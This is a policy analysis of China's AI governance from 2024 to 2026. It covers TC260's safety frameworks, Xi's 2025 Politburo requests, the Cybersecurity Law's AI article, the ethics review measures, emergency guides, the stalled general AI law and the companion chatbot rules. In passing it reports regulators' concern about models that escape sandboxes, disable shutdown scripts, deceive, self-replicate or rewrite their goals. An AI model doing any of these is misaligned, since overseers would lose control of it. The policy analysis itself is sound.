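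TC260 wrote in the framework's opening paragraph that it had drawn up the document to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced in October 2023 at a forum for Belt and Road countries. The framework does not mention the plenum. The Initiative is a short diplomatic text in which China asks other governments, among other things, to keep AI under human control and to support work at the United Nations towards an international body for governing it. The Initiative also calls for "agile governance", for testing based on levels of risk, and for "tiered and category-based management", and version 1.0 of the framework contains all three in nearly the same words.

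The citation and the shared wording suggest that the Initiative influenced the framework more than the plenum did, but they are not conclusive. TC260 published the framework in English as well as Chinese, and a diplomatic initiative was a natural choice to cite for foreign readers. The drafters may also have had internal instructions connected with the plenum. China Media Project traces the idea of a safety regulation system back to the Initiative. If that is right, the plenum clause and the framework both come from the same earlier text. Most likely, work on the framework began some time after October 2023 and the plenum then gave it more political weight. There is no sign that the framework depended on the plenum to appear.

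For version 3.0, the influence seems to have run partly in the other direction, from TC260 to Xi. In July 2026, according to The Straits Times, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the authorities should pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks. TC260 had been using those two labels for its risk categories since the previous September. Xi appears to have borrowed them from the committee, though the terms may also have been circulating more widely among officials. His demand that AI "always remain under human control" dates from the Initiative and is repeated in the principles of version 3.0.

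The summer's incidents are a more immediate explanation for the new material in 3.0, since neither the plenum clause nor the Initiative could have led the drafters to write about sandbox escapes. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes, get around safety boundaries and attack real systems. TC260's box on unexpected behaviour, published two weeks later, describes much the same thing.

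### From guidance to a standard

In principle, a recommendation in the framework hardens in five steps:

1. TC260 describes a risk in the framework and says in general terms what to do about it.
2. The committee draws up a plan of the standards it will need.
3. It recruits organisations to write a standard, and publishes a draft for comment.
4. The national standards authorities issue the final text, as either a recommended or a mandatory standard.
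5. A regulator or customer relies on it, for example in a filing or a state tender.

Labels on AI-generated content are the clearest example of a recommendation that became regulation. Version 1.0 called for standards on explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are hidden in the file. A November 2022 CAC rule had already required watermarks on AI-generated video, but companies often ignored it, and China Media Project found that some video services removed the watermark for paying subscribers.

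On 14 September 2024, five days after the framework, the CAC published a draft rule on labelling and a draft mandatory standard on how to apply the labels. In January 2025 TC260 issued a draft plan, the "AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)", which Sheehan and Singer describe as a map of the standards needed to implement the framework. The CAC and three other agencies issued the final labelling rule in March. The rule and the standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025, less than a year after the framework called for them.

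Labelling moved fast, but the order of events weakens the case that the framework was the cause. Five days is too short to draft a rule and a technical standard, so the CAC must have been working on labelling already, and TC260 included that existing project in the framework. The plan, which should have come before the drafts, came four months after them. Labelling also had an advantage over severe risks, because an existing rule already required it and the new standard only had to make that requirement workable.

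Grading is at an earlier stage. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications. Sheehan and Singer note that regulators in each sector are asked to adapt the framework's scheme to their own field. A finished standard could therefore have a considerable effect if, for example, the health or transport authorities applied it. In this case the framework did come before the standard, and its five levels gave the drafters a starting point.

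TC260 also publishes practice guides, which carry less weight than standards and take less time to produce. A draft guide from January 2026 covers the secure use of AI applications. Its drafters include Huawei, Alibaba's cloud business, two of the largest state banks, and information centres under the health, education and emergency management authorities. Some of these bodies will buy and run AI systems, so the guide may affect purchasing even though it has no legal force. The words "general provisions" in its title suggest that guides for particular sectors will follow.

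In 2026 the committee also set up a separate working group for AI safety standards, WG9. Companies will probably learn more about their future obligations from the group's project list than from the next edition of the framework, because a filing officer can hold them to a standard much more easily than to a statement of principles.

### Concern about severe risks, or a substitute for rules

Several Chinese experts see the frameworks as a real change in official thinking. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the move from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control a "major leap". Neither was likely to be harsh, since both were explaining a document the CAC had sponsored,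 and Wang was doing so on the CAC's own website. The growing detail on loss of control is better evidence, because an agency that wanted only to sound responsible would not need to describe how a model disables its shutdown script.

Sheehan and Singer also conclude that TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for readers in China. The committee released it at a domestic event, a week before the UN General Assembly, where Chinese diplomats presented a different AI initiative. Its domestic audience makes it more likely to reflect what officials think. But the frameworks also have diplomatic uses. The day after version 3.0 came out, reporters asked the foreign ministry about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun pointed to the new framework as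 part of China's response.

The less favourable view is that the frameworks let the CAC appear active without restricting anyone. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the agency had not rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and was keeping its influence through TC260's annual updates. China Media Project called the first version a roadmap, "or even a wishlist". TC260's priorities fit that reading. In version 3.0, it still describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority, and on catastrophic risks it promises only to study principles that countries might agree on.

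The two views are compatible. The people who write the frameworks can worry about severe risks while the leadership remains unwilling to slow the industry, and TC260 cannot overrule the leadership. Guidance is also easier to update as the field changes. TC260 rewrote its account of loss of control twice in two years, which it could hardly have done with a statute. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

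So far, though, the parts of the frameworks that have moved toward formal standards serve older aims. Labels help the authorities trace content, and the proposed grading standard covers applications in ordinary industries. The advice on weapons, deception and self-replication has not become a standard that companies must meet before releasing a model. A mandatory standard on AI agent safety, now being drafted, could change that if it includes tests for the sandbox escapes and deception described in version 3.0.

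## The April 2025 Politburo session and the measures that followed

In April 2025 Xi Jinping led the Politburo's second study session on AI; the first was in October 2018. He called for laws, ethical rules and a system for handling AI emergencies, which was much more specific than the half-sentence in the 2024 plenum decision. Within eleven months Chinese authorities had published documents on all three. But officials had started work on several of them before the session, and only the ethics rules add duties for AI developers.

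### What Xi asked for

The session on 25 April was about strengthening both the development and the regulation of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). Most of the session concerned development. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the full summary as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In it, Xi calls for domestic high-end chips and basic software, wider use of AI in industry, and more computing power. Near the end, he said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and then made five requests in a single sentence. The table matches each request with the document closest to it in subject.

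| Request | Closest answer | Date | Months after the session | New duty for developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | AI article in the revised Cybersecurity Law | Passed 28 October 2025, in force 1 January 2026 | 6 and 8 | No |
| Policy system | 15th Five-Year Plan; 2026 reports of the premier and the NDRC | March 2026 | 10 to 11 | No |
| Application specifications | Version 2.0 of TC260's safety framework | 15 September 2025 | 5 | No |
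| Ethical criteria | Measures on AI ethics review | Draft 7 August 2025, issued 20 March 2026 | 3 and 11 | Some, added to a 2023 rule |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | TC260's emergency response guide | 22 September 2025 | 5 | No |

Xi wanted to strengthen research on AI's basic theory and methods and on chips and software, but he didn't ask for research on AI safety. He mentioned taxes, procurement and financing only as ways to support the technology's growth, and he didn't name a ministry, a deadline or a specific risk. A funder could cite his remarks on risk to justify a safety programme, but he didn't tell any funder to start one.

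Specialists disagreed at the time about what would follow. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments collected by a Stanford University project, Singer read the requests as a sign of "imminent regulatory action". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI were less sure. They pointed out that the standards bodies already had detailed work plans, and said it was unclear whether a speech would speed them up.

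Wagner and Zhou also noted that China's leaders had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented", while the summary of the 2018 session had already used "safe, reliable, and controllable". They noted that the phrase about monitoring, early warning and emergency response was new, but that ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025 referred to similar arrangements. According to ChinaTalk, the phrase closely resembled documents that China's new counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes had circulated at a summit in Paris that winter.

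It is unclear whether the Politburo discussed severe risks. Helen Toner of CSET noted that the summary does not mention large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence, and that the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is known for work on computer vision. Wagner and Zhou considered it plausible, though unconfirmed, that frontier risks were discussed.

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

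The Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016, and the CAC had been trying to amend it since September 2022, mainly to bring it into line with newer laws on data and privacy. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) records that a new draft came out in March 2025, a month before the study session. The bill still contained nothing about AI when it reached the legislature's Standing Committee in September, according to Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025).

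The AI article first appeared in the second draft. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee explained on 24 October that some Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to the spread of AI. The Standing Committee passed the bill four days later.

The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting research on AI theory and algorithms and promoting training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms, strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, and promoting AI's application and sound development. A second paragraph supports the use of AI in cybersecurity. The article assigns all of this to "the state" and requires nothing of companies, laboratories or any particular agency. AI Safety in China, a newsletter published by Concordia AI, notes that the article is in the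 law's chapter on support and promotion, and concludes that it creates no binding obligations for developers. The commitment to support research doesn't specify an amount of funding or mention safety research.

The same revision raised fines steeply, but none of the revised penalty clauses refers to Article 20, the AI article. According to Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure that fail in their cybersecurity duties rose from 1 million yuan to 10 million (about $1.4 million). The maximum for other network operators rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million.

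AI companies can still face the higher fines, because a company that runs a chatbot is normally a network operator too. Under the revised Article 69, an operator that fails to stop and remove prohibited content can be fined up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are particularly severe. The revision therefore increased the penalties AI companies face for failures of content control and network security that the law already covered.

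Article 20 may be more useful later, when regulators need a national law on which to base a departmental rule. Zhang Yanlai, director of a law firm in Zhejiang, argues in Caixin that the article supplies a legal foundation for future AI safety rules. That foundation is thin, since the article doesn't specify any systems, risks or procedures. Still, a CAC official drafting a rule on AI risk assessment can now cite a national law that mentions the subject, which wasn't possible before 2026. The legislature has also turned to adding such clauses to existing laws in place of a general AI law, which has stalled.

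Xi's remarks were probably not a direct instruction to put AI into this law, because the bill that the drafters presented five months later did not include it. The committee's report, as translated by Geopolitechs, also credits Xi's thinking for a different new article, on building China into a "cyber power". The committee was evidently willing to cite him, but for the AI article it cited legislators, local authorities and the public. The published record supports only a more limited influence. The session may have made their proposal easier to accept, and the article's wording on ethics and risk monitoring fits what Xi had asked for.

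### Ethics review reaches the laboratory

Of the measures that followed the session, the ethics measures bind the most people. MIIT and nine other departments released a draft on 7 August 2025 and issued the final text on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026). MIIT announced the final text on 3 April. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) shows that most of the procedural articles are mandatory, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the document a guideline.

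The measures apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They cover universities, research institutes and hospitals as well as companies, and they include in-house work that the CAC's 2023 rules leave out. A university group that trains a model only to write a paper needs no CAC filing, but if the project carries one of these risks, the group now needs ethics approval before starting.

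The review has five steps:

1. The project leader applies to the organisation's own AI ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if there is no suitable committee. The application explains the algorithms, data and tests, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan.
2. At least five committee members meet to review it. They consider social benefit, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy. Under controllability they ask whether the system holds up in extreme situations and whether users can intervene in its operation.
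3. Within 30 days the committee approves the project, asks for changes or rejects it. Complex cases can take longer.
4. If the project is on a special list, the organisation must then apply for a second review by outside experts, who reply within 30 days. The committee makes its final decision on the basis of their opinion.
5. The committee checks approved projects at least once a year, or every six months if they are on the list, and can suspend or stop them.

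The list covers three kinds of project: systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can sway or mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health. State enterprises run by the central government and institutes directly under central bodies apply to the ministry in charge of their field, while everyone else applies to the provincial authorities.

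The second review predates the session. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) translates a rule for all the sciences that took effect on 1 December 2023, almost 17 months before Xi spoke. The rule's appendix lists the same three kinds of AI project, along with research on human embryos and brain implants. The outside panel must include at least five specialists in the field, as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the original committee may not sit on it, and two-thirds of the panel must agree.

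Article 26 of the 2026 measures also lets an organisation skip the second review, by outside experts, if the project already goes through a registration, filing or licensing procedure that checks compliance with ethical requirements. Public chatbots go through the CAC's filing, so many of the models that can influence opinion will probably qualify. The second review will then matter mainly for the other two categories and for research that never leads to a public service.

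In most cases the first and only reviewer is a committee inside the organisation that wants to do the project, so Geopolitechs' comparison of the new system to the regulation of medicines seems too strong. Smaller developers may also be able to argue that they don't need a committee, because the relevant article of the measures refers back to the 2023 rule, which made one compulsory only where research touches on ethically sensitive areas. Geopolitechs, however, reads the measures as requiring every organisation that develops AI to set one up.

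The measures give little attention to severe risks. A driverless car or an automated medical system would fall under the third category on the list, but a general-purpose model that could help someone design a pathogen or break into a network might not fall under any of the three. A committee could still raise such dangers, because its remit includes "life and health". "Public order" can also be read in more than one way. CSET's introduction to its translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, describes the purpose as checking that technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". MIIT and MOST can change the list without rewriting the measures, so they could add dangerous capabilities fairly easily.

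For penalties, the measures refer to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the law on scientific progress. The 2023 rule still applies to anything the new measures don't cover, and it requires the body managing a government-funded project to investigate ethics violations in the project and punish those responsible. Academics may well worry about that more than about a fine. Neither rule funds safety research, although the new measures encourage work on tools for evaluating and auditing risk.

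Officials have presented the measures as part of a longer programme. MIIT's science and technology department traced them to a 2022 Party and government opinion on research ethics, the 2023 rule and the July 2024 plenum's call to strengthen ethics governance. The department didn't mention the April 2025 session, which is notable because ministries readily credit Xi. Wei Yiming, an expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), likewise called the measures an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing system. The session may have sped up the draft that appeared three months later, but MIIT would very likely have written AI ethics rules without it.

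The 2026 text adds mostly AI-specific provisions: more detailed applications, review criteria for models and algorithms, the outside service centres, and a leading role for MIIT. Implementation has only begun. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that MIIT started a pilot in May in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, and cites algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the problems that prompted it.

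### Emergency response

Work on emergency response had also started before Xi asked for it. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security* (2024) shows that TC260 published a draft guide on 18 December 2024, four months before the session, and gave the public two weeks to comment. The national emergency plan followed in February 2025 and listed AI security incidents among the hazards to monitor, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260 issued the finished guide on 22 September 2025.

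The guide is for companies that provide generative AI services. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten categories of incident, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. A company grades an incident on a four-level scale by the importance of the affected service and data, the loss to business and the harm to society. Concordia's newsletter gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of level 1, "especially major", and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of level 2, "major". Levels 3 and 4 are for significant and general incidents.

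Companies should prepare for incidents by forming a response team, holding drills and keeping their test questions up to date. Once the service is running, they should monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters in real time, with automatic alerts. If an incident occurs, they should grade it, contain it (for example, by suspending the service or retraining the model) and report significant cases to the regulator. Afterwards, they should investigate and revise their plans. TC260 took this sequence from China's Emergency Response Law, which applies it to floods, accidents and epidemics.

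The guide has no legal force, so companies must follow the reporting step only where another rule requires it. According to the newsletter, the guide's coverage of severe risks is limited to brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks, with nothing on loss of control or other dangerous forms of misuse. Because the guide is written for service providers, it offers little help to a developer whose unreleased model escapes from a test environment.

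*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about the direction of policy. It takes the mention of AI beside earthquakes in the national plan as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. It could be, but the list doesn't show which AI incidents the planners had in mind, and the level 1 example in TC260's own guide is about misinformation. The paper also acknowledges that current Chinese rules mainly address content and security harms.

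Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards if its model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. The developer would set the thresholds and safeguards in the preparation phase, then test the model against them regularly in the monitoring phase to detect danger before an accident. TC260's guide contains no such thresholds.

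Some monitoring of dangerous capabilities takes place outside the guide. In November 2025 CAICT published tests of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often a person without expertise could get complete attack code. But there is no public sign that CAICT's results feed into a national warning system. Nearly a year after Xi called for an emergency mechanism for AI, Miao Wei, a former head of MIIT, was still proposing in March 2026 that several departments set one up and hold regular drills.

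### Xi's phrase in the Five-Year Plan

The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, briefly mentioned AI safety once, in a call to speed up innovation in AI safety technology. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds much more on the subject in the plan for 2026 to 2030, which the government published in March 2026. The new plan mentions AI 30 times, and several of its sections deal with safety and governance. The government plans to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, improve laws and ethics guidelines, and manage risk throughout an AI system's life, with "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response".

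That last phrase is nearly identical to Xi's, with "safety" in place of "technology". Since his phrase was new in April 2025, this is better evidence of influence than anything in the Cybersecurity Law or the ethics measures. But the planners adopted only his wording, and the quoted passage does not specify who should build the warning system. The ministries' own plans could do so before 2030.

The planners were also cautious about naming risks, giving only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as examples. The 14th plan referred to safety technology, which suggests research, while most of the safety material that the newsletter describes in the 15th concerns supervision. The 15th plan's safety text is longer, but it isn't clearly a better sign of new research funding.

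The 2025 annual reports came out in March, just before the study session, so they can be compared with the 2026 reports to see what changed. In 2025 the NDRC referred briefly to integrating safety and ethics into AI research and applications. Its 2026 report calls for progress on AI legislation and faster construction of an "AI safety risk prevention and control framework". The premier's 2026 work report includes "improving AI governance", the first mention of AI governance in a work report. Both changes fit Xi's requests, but neither is specific enough to trace to him with confidence. AI agents and open models were also spreading quickly at the time, which would have given officials reason enough to write more about governance.

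Ministers speaking to the press during the same March meetings gave a further hint of where the work would go. MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, chose to "especially emphasize" safety and said that AI must remain under people's control. His ministry issued the ethics measures later that month. Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, whose ministry supervises the national research programmes, briefly listed AI among the frontier technologies that need stronger research. The newsletter reports no comment from him on safety.

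## The general AI law that has not been passed

Xi listed laws first among his requests in April 2025. The State Council had announced plans for a general AI law two years earlier, and officials said at least five times in 2026 that they were working on AI legislation. By early December 2026 the legislature had not passed a general law, and no government body had published a draft. Unlike a departmental rule, such a law could create a regulator with authority over other agencies, or give the government the power to halt work on a dangerous model.

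### From a named bill to a topic

Each year, the State Council publishes a plan of the bills it will draft and send to the legislature. The NPC Standing Committee publishes its own annual plan of the bills it expects to review, and a plan for each five-year term.

The wording of each entry shows how far along a bill is. When the State Council says it will submit a bill (*tiqing*, 提请), the responsible ministry should finish the text that year. When it says it is only preparing to submit one (*yubei tiqing*, 预备提请), the ministry should be drafting, but it can fail to finish that year without breaking a commitment. An entry that gives only a subject, such as AI legislation, does not commit anyone to producing a text. The work could end in a law, amendments to other laws or nothing.

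| Year | Plan | Entry on AI | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | State Council | Preparing to submit a draft AI law | Drafting, without a deadline |
| 2023 | Standing Committee, five-year plan | No AI law among the listed bills | None |
| 2024 | State Council | Preparing to submit a draft AI law | Drafting, without a deadline |
| 2025 | State Council | Legislative work on AI's healthy development | Work on a subject, with no named bill |
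| 2025 | Standing Committee | AI legislation | Work on a subject, with no published draft |
| 2026 | State Council, as the justice ministry described its priorities | Comprehensive legislation for AI's sound development | Priority work, without a submission date |
| 2026 | Standing Committee | AI legislation | Work on a subject, with no published draft |

The AI law therefore never reached the stage at which the government promises to submit a finished bill. The State Council stopped naming the law in its plans in May 2025, only weeks after Xi called for AI laws. The new wording gave drafters more freedom, and that October the legislature added an AI article to the Cybersecurity Law. *AI Safety in China* concluded from the vaguer plans that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent.

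The word "comprehensive" in 2026 points more clearly to a single broad statute than the Party Central Committee's wording did in October 2025. In its recommendations for the new Five-Year Plan, the committee asked for better AI laws, but in the same sentence it asked for better regulations, policies, standards and ethical norms, according to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. Ministries could therefore respond without a new law.

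### The scholars' drafts

Legal scholars wrote the only full drafts of a general AI law that are available, and these drafts have no legal standing. Under the Legislation Law, only the State Council, certain other state bodies or a group of at least ten Standing Committee members can submit a bill to the Standing Committee, and none of them has introduced a scholars' draft.

The two best-known drafts come from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, and a group led by the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL). The comparison below draws on Legal 500's law-firm guide, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, and the English text of the CUPL draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

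| | CASS draft | CUPL draft |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Licences for high-risk AI activities | Providers must show users any licence or filing their product has |
| Most capable models | Separate obligations for foundation models, the large models on which other products run | Closer supervision of advanced systems and of "critical AI" |
| Regulator | A dedicated AI regulator | A "main oversight department" for AI, at provincial level and above |

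Licensing would be the largest change for companies. The CAC's filing requirement already works much like a licence for public chatbots, but a law could make its power to license explicit and extend it to other activities.

The CUPL draft would apply to the development of AI as well as its provision and use, so it would cover the in-house models that the CAC exempted in 2023. Developers and providers would have to assess and explain the safety risks of their products and set up human supervision. Individuals could reject a decision made solely by AI if it significantly affected their rights, and ask for a new one with human participation.

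Of the draft's first 36 articles, 18 are about promoting AI. They would provide special funding for basic research, tax credits for companies that run key projects and public computing power for small firms. One article supports work on cybersecurity, data security and algorithmic security, which is the closest these provisions come to funding safety research. It doesn't specify an amount or a funder.

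AI Safety in China summarises an essay by Zhou Hui, who led the CASS draft, in which he warns that a future superintelligent system could threaten human survival. He proposes that the State Council be allowed to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This power would be a further measure after the general law, so it is even less likely to arrive soon. Zhou also concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether a comprehensive law is needed.

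In October 2026, four Zhejiang University institutions published version 1.0 of a newer draft that takes more account of companies' complaints. Scholars told Caixin that it protects users' rights while responding to complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on smaller firms. These complaints concern rules already in force, so a general law could reduce some of the burden on companies.

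### What officials promised in 2026

Five officials spoke about the legislation between March and November:

- In March, during the annual session of the legislature, justice minister He Rong said the government would speed up research on legislation for AI and other fields that year, Caixin reports.
- On 27 May, vice justice minister Wu Zeng listed comprehensive AI legislation among the priorities for 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*.
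- On 31 July, the NDRC promised to speed up the legislative process for an AI law, according to Securities Times. The technology site IT Home reported the same promise from a press conference held by the commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi.
- In August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reports.
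- On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's innovation and high-technology department, said China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法).

Sun and He promised research, while Wu, the NDRC and Wang spoke about legislation itself. Sun was still talking about research after the NDRC had promised to speed up the legislative process, so the five statements don't show steady progress towards a bill. Wu and He promised work on the legislation in 2026, but none of the reported remarks includes a date for publishing a draft or sending it to the Standing Committee.

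Wang gave the most detail, and Caixin quotes him as describing two lines of work. In the first, the government would review its experience of governing AI and use it to build the main framework of an AI legal system. In the second, it would improve legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and set safety standards and ethical norms for AI systems throughout their life cycle. The second could produce many narrow rules and standards even if the general law was never passed.

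Foreign coverage made the plan sound more definite. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report, presented it as one of the fullest sets of guidelines yet for preventing loss of control. The remarks Caixin quotes promise faster work but don't mention loss of control or say that any standard is ready.

According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, Wang also said developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. A legal duty to do this would go beyond the voluntary incident guide of September 2025, especially if it covered unreleased models. Wang also promised "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under looser rules, and regular reviews of how the rules work. Báo Mới reports that companies would get transition periods and guidance to help them comply.

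China still had no comprehensive AI law in early December, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. If the Standing Committee took up a bill in early 2027, the usual six to fourteen months of reviews would end between summer 2027 and spring 2028.

### Fear of slowing the industry

The five officials didn't explain in the reported remarks why the law is taking so long. One likely reason is that the leadership doesn't want to burden an industry it expects to drive growth. The government's "AI Plus" programme aims for more than 70 per cent use of new intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027, and 90 per cent by 2030.

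People close to policy openly defend this priority. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He was responding to calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow frontier development, so his remark is only indirect evidence about the law. He also accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and a general law could contain such restrictions. At the same forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, called for mandatory incident reporting.

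Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, addresses legislation more directly. People's Daily Online quotes her as saying that trying to write perfect rules early in a technology's life is "unrealistic and potentially stifling". Wang's transition periods and sandboxes also make sense if officials are worried about the cost to companies.

Sheehan, quoted in Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line*, says that existing testing requirements initially delayed some model launches and pushed some companies away from generative AI. He also argues that China has stayed competitive despite these rules, which weakens the economic case for delaying a law. But officials may hesitate because a departmental rule is much easier to loosen than a statute, as when the CAC softened its 2023 draft within three months.

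### Disagreement among agencies

A general law would also have to settle which agency is in charge. Legal 500 lists the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry, the market regulator and several others as sharing responsibility for AI. The dedicated regulator in the CASS draft would presumably take over some of these agencies' powers, which would give them a reason to resist it.

Procuratorate Daily, the newspaper of China's prosecutors, complained in October 2026 that law-making by department leaves each agency looking after its own area and creates gaps between them. Zhou similarly criticizes poor coordination and unclear authority. Both describe fragmented regulation, which would be a reason to pass a general law, but neither shows that any agency has blocked one.

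The five officials came from the justice ministry, the NDRC and the foreign ministry. None represented the CAC, which has written most of the existing AI rules. This may mean that the agencies disagree about who should lead, or the CAC may be contributing out of public view. The justice ministry's prominence isn't surprising, because it normally coordinates the government's bills. Disagreement among agencies has the least direct evidence of the explanations for the delay, although such disputes rarely become public in China.

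### A preference for narrow rules

There is better evidence that Chinese officials prefer to regulate one problem at a time, which Legal 500 calls the "small-incision" approach. Regulators write a rule for a particular technology, such as recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, and base it on existing cybersecurity and data laws. They have continued to do so in 2026, for example with rules on AI companions.

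Supporters see the narrow rules as preparation for a general law. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, a law-firm newsletter, recommends rules for individual sectors first and a national law "once the necessary conditions are in place", but doesn't specify those conditions. It suggests using the next three to five years to clarify who is liable for harm and, when appropriate, to move algorithm registration and security assessments into higher-level legislation. On that schedule, a general law in 2026 would have been early. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars, nevertheless opens by saying that China intends to accelerate legislation on AI governance.

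Local authorities are part of the same strategy. In October 2026, the state news magazine Liaowang described local AI legislation as a way to explore how to reach more forward-looking national safety rules. Local laws let the central government see how an approach works before applying it across the country, but they also give officials a reason to put off national rules.

Narrow measures can also move ahead without the general law. In late November, the National Data Administration published draft opinions with 12 measures on data for AI, etnet reports. AI companies would have to take reasonable steps to stop their systems producing illegal content, and could use those steps as grounds for reduced liability. The draft came out less than four weeks after Wang promised better legislation on data, so the agency had probably started writing it before he spoke.

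The preference for narrow rules is the best explanation because it accounts for both the lack of a general AI law and the steady output of other measures. It is also compatible with the other explanations, because a narrow rule does less harm to the industry if it turns out to be a mistake, and the agencies can write one without agreeing on a single regulator.

The approach has limits in court. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted in Procuratorate Daily, says judges can use the 2023 generative AI rules to decide what care a company should have taken. But because these are departmental rules, judges can't use them as the direct legal basis for deciding whether training a model infringed copyright. Settling that question requires changes to the Copyright Law or guidance from the courts.

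The narrow rules also leave gaps on severe risks, since most of them apply to products and services that people already use. The ethics measures of March 2026 cover research, but they don't give the State Council the power to suspend work on a dangerous model, a power Zhou proposes.

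## Companion chatbots and AI agents, 2025 to 2026

While the general law stalled, the CAC and other agencies wrote separate policies for two kinds of product that were spreading quickly. Companion chatbots act as a friend, partner or relative. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, such as booking a trip or reorganising computer files. Companion services now fall under a binding rule with fines. The policy document on agents has no penalties, and a mandatory standard for them is still being drafted. The CAC cited Xi when it explained the agent policy, but reports of harm seem to have prompted the companion rule.

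### The companion rule

The CAC published its draft on 27 December 2025 and accepted comments until 25 January 2026. On 10 April it joined the NDRC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator in issuing the final Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July. The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. The law firm Latham & Watkins concludes in its summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), that the Measures probably don't apply to foreign providers or internal research.

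A company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China has to:

- assess its safety before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office;
- tell users that they are talking to an AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use;
- step in if a user is clearly about to commit suicide or is losing a large sum of money, and contact a guardian or emergency contact;
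- end the conversation when the user asks to leave.

App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing before they list it, so a company that skips these steps risks losing its main route to customers.

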